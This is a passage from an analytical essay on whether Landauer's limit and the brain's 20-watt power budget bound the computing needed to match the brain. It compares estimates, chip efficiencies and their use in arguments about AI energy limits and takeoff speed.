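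Wasting so little energy is extremely hard. Nvidia's V100 uses about a billion times 0.69 kT for each FLOP. Carlsmith quotes Frank's prediction that the engineering needed for practical reversible computers will one day make today's best devices look as crude as chiselling stone tablets. One reason for the difficulty, Christiano explains, is that a reversible computer cannot spend energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step, as an ordinary computer can, so its design has to work for whatever states the relevant parts are in.

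Several features of the brain make this sort of precision unlikely:

- Kaplan points out that neurons make their signals large enough to stand out from noise, and that this wastes heat.
- Neurons rely on diffusion, which increases entropy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank contrasts this with reversible circuits, which can use inertia to carry signals close to the speed of light with very little loss.
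- Riedel notes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires for the few bits that specify the movement. The excess is probably due in part to redundancy, since a nerve has many moving parts.

Kaplan is also wary of examples from molecular biology. RNA synthesis, which Bennett described as reversible in practice, may be reversible only in the way that zipping up a jacket is. Someone can undo it, but both directions produce waste heat.

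By Meier's figure, one synaptic event uses 3.4 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit. If synaptic events did all the brain's computing, each would have to do as much useful work as 3.4 million FLOPs before matching the brain's performance could require more than 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Once the argument depends on how much energy the brain's parts use, 0.69 kT has no special significance. Christiano is willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP. At 25 kT per molecule, that is at least 250 kT, or about 360 times the Landauer limit. The table shows the ceiling for different assumed energies per operation, if one FLOP can reproduce each operation.

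| Least energy per operation | In kT | Ceiling at 20 watts (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 0.69 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| One ATP molecule | 25 | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules (Christiano) | 250 | 1.9 × 10^19 |
| One synaptic event (Meier) | 2.3 million | 2 × 10^15 |

Carlsmith rightly finds the hardware arguments stronger than the arguments about erasure, since they depend less on assumptions about how the brain processes information. But they compare the brain's energy supply with the energy its parts seem to need, and no longer use Landauer's principle to link the two. They also depend more on biology than the original argument did. The last row of the table depends on synaptic events being the brain's basic operations and on each being worth one FLOP, which is close to what the mechanistic method already assumes.

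The hardware arguments would fail if the brain also computed in some unnoticed way that used very little energy, which Frank considers possible. One candidate is the chemical reactions that keep conditions inside a cell stable, which run close to equilibrium and might release less than kT per useful operation. Slow changes in the strength of synapses might also use less energy per update than spikes do.

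Such processes could matter even if they used little of the brain's energy. If 1 percent of the brain's power went to operations that each released 0.01 kT, the brain could perform 4.7 × 10^21 of them per second, not far below the original ceiling. Frank knows of no evidence that such processes contribute to thought, but also of none that rules it out. He suspects any effects would be subtle and gradual, and would add little to the work of simulating the brain.

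### What the experts and Carlsmith concluded

Kaplan, Riedel and Christiano think the brain's performance is very unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the bound allows, but for somewhat different reasons. Kaplan calls the calculation a "very reasonable loose upper bound" and thinks the true figure is many orders of magnitude lower. He compares the calculation to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still finds it a useful reply to people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

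Riedel also expects the true figure to be much lower, because most processes that produce entropy in the brain, such as cell maintenance, have nothing to do with computing. Christiano denies that erasure alone sets any bound on FLOP/s, but he is very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough, based on how much energy he thinks a FLOP's worth of work must take.

Wallace doubted that Landauer's principle could produce an informative upper bound on FLOP/s. Stephen Larson, who runs the company MetaCell and co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm, was also sceptical. Open Philanthropy consulted him about the computing needed to model living nervous systems, and he thought the brain might contain computational processes that don't erase bits.

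Frank accepted the limit on erasures but was reluctant to convert it into a limit on FLOP/s, because so little is known about which brain processes matter to thought. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of the mind could leave out any subtle reversible processes, but he was not confident either way.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about Landauer's principle, and Christiano agrees with them there. They disagree with him about how likely the brain is to contain reversible processes that matter. The supporters' agreement is limited evidence on that question because their expertise is in physics and computing. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted were less willing to set a limit. Erik De Schutter thought it too early to say how much biological detail might matter. Konrad Kording said that if each neuron were equivalent to a three-layer artificial network,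 the brain would need about 10^20 multiplications per second, which is still well under the ceiling. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He thought even 10^20 or 10^21 was probably more than enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He relied partly on the experts' confidence, partly on finding their assumptions plausible, and partly on the lower numbers that other methods generally gave. He didn't regard the result as a clean upper bound set by a hard physical limit.

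He separately considered a model that represents every neuron and synapse and gives each roughly the role it has in the brain. He gave about a 5 percent chance that such a model would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. One reason he didn't give a lower probability was that the brain might use continuous quantities, very fine timing or complex chemistry in ways that are easy for it but take a great deal of arithmetic to reproduce.

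Carlsmith suggests looking elsewhere in biology for a counterexample, a system that uses less than 0.69 kT to do something useful that would take a computer more than one FLOP. The ribosome is one of the most efficient cases known, but it is not an obvious counterexample. It uses about 107 times 0.69 kT to add each amino acid, so it would be one only if choosing the right amino acid out of 20 took a computer more than about 107 FLOPs. A computer can make the same choice by looking up a three-letter code in a table of 64 entries.

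## How the bound has been used in arguments about AI

Some writers on AI treat the maximum rate at which the brain could erase bits under Landauer's limit as a cap on the computing power that AI could need to match people. Others start from how much more energy the brain uses than the limit requires and argue about how much more energy-efficient a machine could be.

### What the ceiling excludes

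The table compares the upper bound with other estimates of required FLOP/s. The last column divides 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second, the most the brain could perform on 20 watts, by each estimate to give the maximum number of erasures per FLOP.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Erasures per FLOP that 20 watts allows |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses, low end (Carlsmith) | 10^13 | 670 million |
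| Neurons and synapses, median guess (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 6.7 million |
| Neurons and synapses, high end (Carlsmith) | 10^17 | 67,000 |
| Spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 6,700 |
| A three-layer network for each neuron (Kording) | 10^20 | 67 |
| A large network fitted to one neuron, scaled up (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 10^21 | 6.7 |
| Detailed electrical activity (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 0.67 |
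| Electrical activity and metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 0.00067 |

If each FLOP counts as one erasure, the ceiling excludes only the last two rows as requirements for matching the brain. The estimate of 10^22 exceeds the ceiling by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the rounding error in an estimate given only as a power of ten, so only 10^25 is clearly excluded. If each FLOP counts as 8 erasures, the ceiling also excludes 10^21.

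Carlsmith's own range lies so far below the ceiling that the ceiling does not narrow it. The ceiling matters more to people who think the range is too low, and Carlsmith lists several reasons why it might be. One is that a model might have to update every synapse each millisecond, not just when a spike arrives, which would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Another is that some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. Updating 10^15 synapses that often takes 10^20 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, and the ceiling allows only 67 FLOPs per update at that rate. A model that also needed 1,000 FLOPs of chemistry per update would exceed the ceiling, so anyone proposing one would have to explain how the brain does that much computation on 20 watts.

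### A Hodgkin–Huxley model at every synapse

Sandberg compared the bound with a simulation that runs the Hodgkin–Huxley model at every synapse. Each synapse takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, so simulating a whole brain with 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron takes 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The corrected ceiling is 7 times as high as that, rather than 16.6 times. Sandberg had already noted that a simulation that erased a few digits per operation would hit the limit "straight away". At 8 erasures per FLOP, the simulation would need at least 23 watts, which is enough to hit the limit.

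The margin also depends on the number of synapses, falling from a factor of 56 with 10^14 synapses to 5.6 with 10^15. The choice of model matters more. Applying the simpler neuron model, which needs 13 FLOPs per millisecond, at every synapse would take about 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 650 times less than the ceiling. Using one Hodgkin–Huxley section per neuron, instead of one per synapse, would take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

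The brain therefore cannot be solving these equations in irreversible 8-bit arithmetic at every synapse, but nobody thinks it is, since a membrane doesn't calculate its own voltage. The comparison would be troubling only if thought depended on details that only the full equations could reproduce. The brain would then have to do the equivalent of one useful FLOP for every seven bit erasures that physics allows, even though its known parts use thousands or millions of times more energy than the limit requires. More plausibly, most of the simulation's arithmetic is unnecessary.

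### What running AI systems show

AI systems already in use provide more direct evidence about how much computing is enough. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly two FLOPs for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. NVIDIA's published performance charts for its 2026 hardware include a model with 2 trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, such a model needs at most about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per user, plus some more to consult a long text. The true figure is lower because this type of model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

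This rate is about 17 million times below the ceiling and slightly below Carlsmith's median guess. If a system running at this rate does a task as well and as quickly as a person, then the task does not need 10^21 FLOP/s, even if the brain uses that much. If matching the person takes 50 copies working together, the total rate is 50 times higher but still about 340,000 times below the ceiling.

A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success about how much compute the task needs, because the model may lack training or memory rather than FLOP/s. Success at some tasks also doesn't cap the compute needed for all of them. Carlsmith reports an estimate by the technology researcher Eric Drexler that starts from a speech recogniser using 10^9 FLOP/s. If recognising speech takes at least a thousandth of the brain's capacity, the whole brain needs no more than about 10^12 FLOP/s. The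 assumed fraction is the weak point, and Carlsmith compares a similar calculation for vision to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

### Chips in units of kT ln 2

Carlsmith's example chip, the V100 of 2017, used about 10^9 times the Landauer limit per FLOP. NVIDIA's leading chip of 2026, the Rubin, has a peak speed of 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, according to the company's June 2026 datasheet. A note to the performance charts lists an assumed power of 1,800 watts per chip. Dividing the power by the peak speed gives 5.1 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, or 17 million times the limit.

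| Hardware | Joules per FLOP | Multiple of the limit, per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 3.0 × 10^-12 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4.5 × 10^-13 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.0 × 10^-13 | 3.5 × 10^7 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5.1 × 10^-14 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 100-megawatt Rubin data centre, 4-bit | 7.1 × 10^-14 | 2.4 × 10^7 |
| Brain, if it does the work of 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^-14 | 6.7 × 10^6 |

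These are peak speeds, and real programs run slower. Rival chips are in the same range. *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists AMD's MI455X at 40 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and Google's TPU 8t at 12.6 × 10^15.

Energy per FLOP has fallen 58-fold since the V100, but much of that comes from using numbers with fewer bits. At 16 bits, the improvement is less than sevenfold.

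A multiple per FLOP also combines the number of bits a FLOP erases with the energy the chip uses on each. If an 8-bit FLOP erases 8 bits, Rubin uses 4.3 million times the limit on each bit. If it erases 512, as in the gate count for a simple 8-bit multiplier, the multiple is about 68,000. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* splits the gap for a games console that performs 10^13 FLOP/s on 200 watts. It attributes six of the ten orders of magnitude between the console and the limit to erasures per FLOP, one to inefficiency, and perhaps three to physical constraints. The six come from a rough estimate of a million transistor switches per FLOP, five times the count for a V100 in which every transistor switches at every tick. But if the split is even roughly right, better transistors alone would leave most of the gap, and closing the rest would take a different kind of logic.

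Rubin's energy efficiency relative to the brain depends almost entirely on the estimate used for the brain's FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip uses 2.6 times as much energy per 4-bit FLOP as the brain. At 10^17 it uses about 260 times as much, and at 10^13 the brain uses nearly 40 times as much as the chip.

### Ten terawatts for a thinking machine

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that energy would hold AI back for a long time. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillionth as much. If computers doubled their efficiency every three years, closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

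Sandberg answered by estimating how much computing Krauss's 10 terawatts implied. The world's computers at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or 10^22 with more efficient graphics processors. Both figures are higher than most published estimates for the brain; the median in one collection was 10^18. Sandberg also pointed out that graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well, which is surely more than a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. Computing efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three.

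Landauer's limit strengthens this reply. A brain equal to 10^22 FLOP/s would have to do the equivalent of more than one FLOP for every bit it could erase, so the higher reading of Krauss's claim implies a brain more efficient than the limit allows.

Hardware has since exceeded the lower reading as well. By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips reaches 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. Krauss's 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take about 29 megawatts on this hardware, or 250 megawatts at 16 bits. On Krauss's schedule, eleven years of progress should have cut the requirement only from 10 terawatts to about 800 gigawatts. Much of the error was in the starting point, an average over all the world's computers, which included many old and inefficient ones. Good graphics processors from 2015 would have needed only about 16 gigawatts.

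A single very large site could now reach even the upper bound, read as 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This would take about 480 megawatts of Rubin hardware running at peak speed on 4-bit numbers. The bound is therefore no longer a distant target for someone who treats it as the most computing that AI could need.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make an argument like Krauss's in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that the energy use of present-day semiconductors will prevent superintelligence, because such a system would have to surpass a large population and not just one brain. The argument works only if the FLOP/s assumed for each person is near the top of the range, where there is the least evidence. The 100-megawatt data centre can do the arithmetic of 1.4 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but of only about one brain at 10^21.

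In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) uses the Landauer limit itself in examining what might determine whether a single AI comes to dominate the world or many AIs coexist. Thermodynamic efficiency is one of the paper's six constraints. Takahashi estimates that a 10-bit FLOP must dissipate about 10^-18 joules, while the brain uses 10^-15 joules for each of its 10^16 calculations per second. Takahashi concludes that physics does not rule out an everyday device with the brain's computing power, but that far greater performance on conventional digital computers would need a lot of energy.

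The first conclusion is sound, but the limit doesn't support the second. Takahashi's inputs give about 10^-19 joules per FLOP, a tenth of the published figure. At that rate, a machine a million times as fast as the brain would run on about a kilowatt. A large energy bill would come from real chips using far more energy than the limit requires, which better engineering could change.

### Yudkowsky and Cannell on the room above the brain

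Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, used the brain's distance from the limit to argue that machines could far surpass us. In a 2021 passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because it has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane after a spike. He allowed that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100 percent efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to perfect it. Large brains are recent, and he saw no reason to expect them to be near any limit.

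Cannell agreed about why the gap matters. According to *Brain Efficiency*, if the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware can improve about a millionfold after it matches the brain. That would take perhaps two decades at the ordinary rate of progress, though AI systems that design better hardware might achieve it much sooner. But if the brain is near the practical limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, and the takeoff, meaning the rise of AI from human level to far beyond it, would be slower.

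Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree less about the amount of energy than it appears. Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analogue multiplication is about 320,000 times the Landauer limit, close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. Yudkowsky treats this energy as waste, while Cannell treats it as necessary for precision in hardware that cannot recover the energy of its signals. Yudkowsky is right that physics permits computation with less energy. Cannell's claim, once narrowed to conventional computers, is about what engineers are likely to build soon, and it depends on how much energy reliability and wiring require, which is disputed.

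Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objected that Cannell's conclusion about takeoff would not follow even if the brain were at the limit. One wrote that a developer who wants more computing can "just make more GPUs". Another pointed out that an AI that rewrites its own code gets more out of the same operations without changing the efficiency of its chips. A limit on joules per operation does not restrict this kind of improvement.

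Cannell replied that expanding chip production takes time. NVIDIA was then making fewer than a million high-end chips a year, and even a tenfold increase could not happen quickly. Cannell argued separately against large gains from software, on the grounds that the brain's algorithms are also fairly efficient, but called this argument "softer and less quantitative".

The objection succeeds against the thermodynamic argument. Efficiency determines how much computing a given power supply can run, but developers can add power, which is currently cheap compared with labour. An 1,800-watt chip uses about 90 times as much power as a brain, yet at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $1,600 a year. A machine that used that much power could still do a skilled worker's job at a profit, if the chips themselves were affordable.

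Memory may be a tighter constraint than energy. Cannell estimated that a single graphics processor of 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand processors could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at once. Fewer processors would be needed now. At 5 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold about 63 terabytes, roughly the fast memory of three racks of 72 Rubin chips each.

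### Forecasts that start from the limit

Estimates for conventional silicon chips leave much less room for improvement than Landauer's limit does. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu used a simple model of these chips and estimated that their energy efficiency could improve a further 50- to 1,000-fold. Even a thousandfold improvement on Rubin would leave the energy used by an 8-bit FLOP about 35,000 times above Landauer's limit.

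*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses the Landauer limit in a forecast of how far AI could go if it began to improve itself. The paper takes each 8-bit FLOP to erase 10 bits, 8 for the lost input and 2 for intermediate steps. One joule could then power at most 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. Chips at the time performed about 10^13 FLOPs per joule, as does Nvidia's Rubin at 8 bits, so the gap is a factor of about 3 million. Forethought expects improvements in conventional chips to provide a factor of about 200 and new technology to provide the rest, and notes that reversible computing could go further.

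The allowance of 10 erasures is generous because it assumes that designers can eliminate nearly all of the roughly 512 erasures in a simple 8-bit multiplier. If they cannot, the gap shrinks to about 68,000, which removes nearly two of the six orders of magnitude in the forecast.

That would change the overall forecast only slightly, because the energy efficiency of chips is a small part of it. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply the effect of a given amount of computing by about 10^12, and that chip production could grow by a factor of 10^5 using solar power collected on Earth. With another factor of 10^6 from more efficient chips, the total is 10^23. Without that factor, it is 10^17.

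The software estimate, however, depends on how much the brain computes. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOPs, or 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years. It compares this with a future model trained on 10^29 FLOPs and infers that training could become at least 10^5 times as efficient. If the brain instead performed the equivalent of 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 10^30 FLOPs, more than the model's training, and the comparison would no longer support that inference. The Landauer ceiling rules out 10^21 FLOP/s only if each FLOP corresponds to at least seven erasures.
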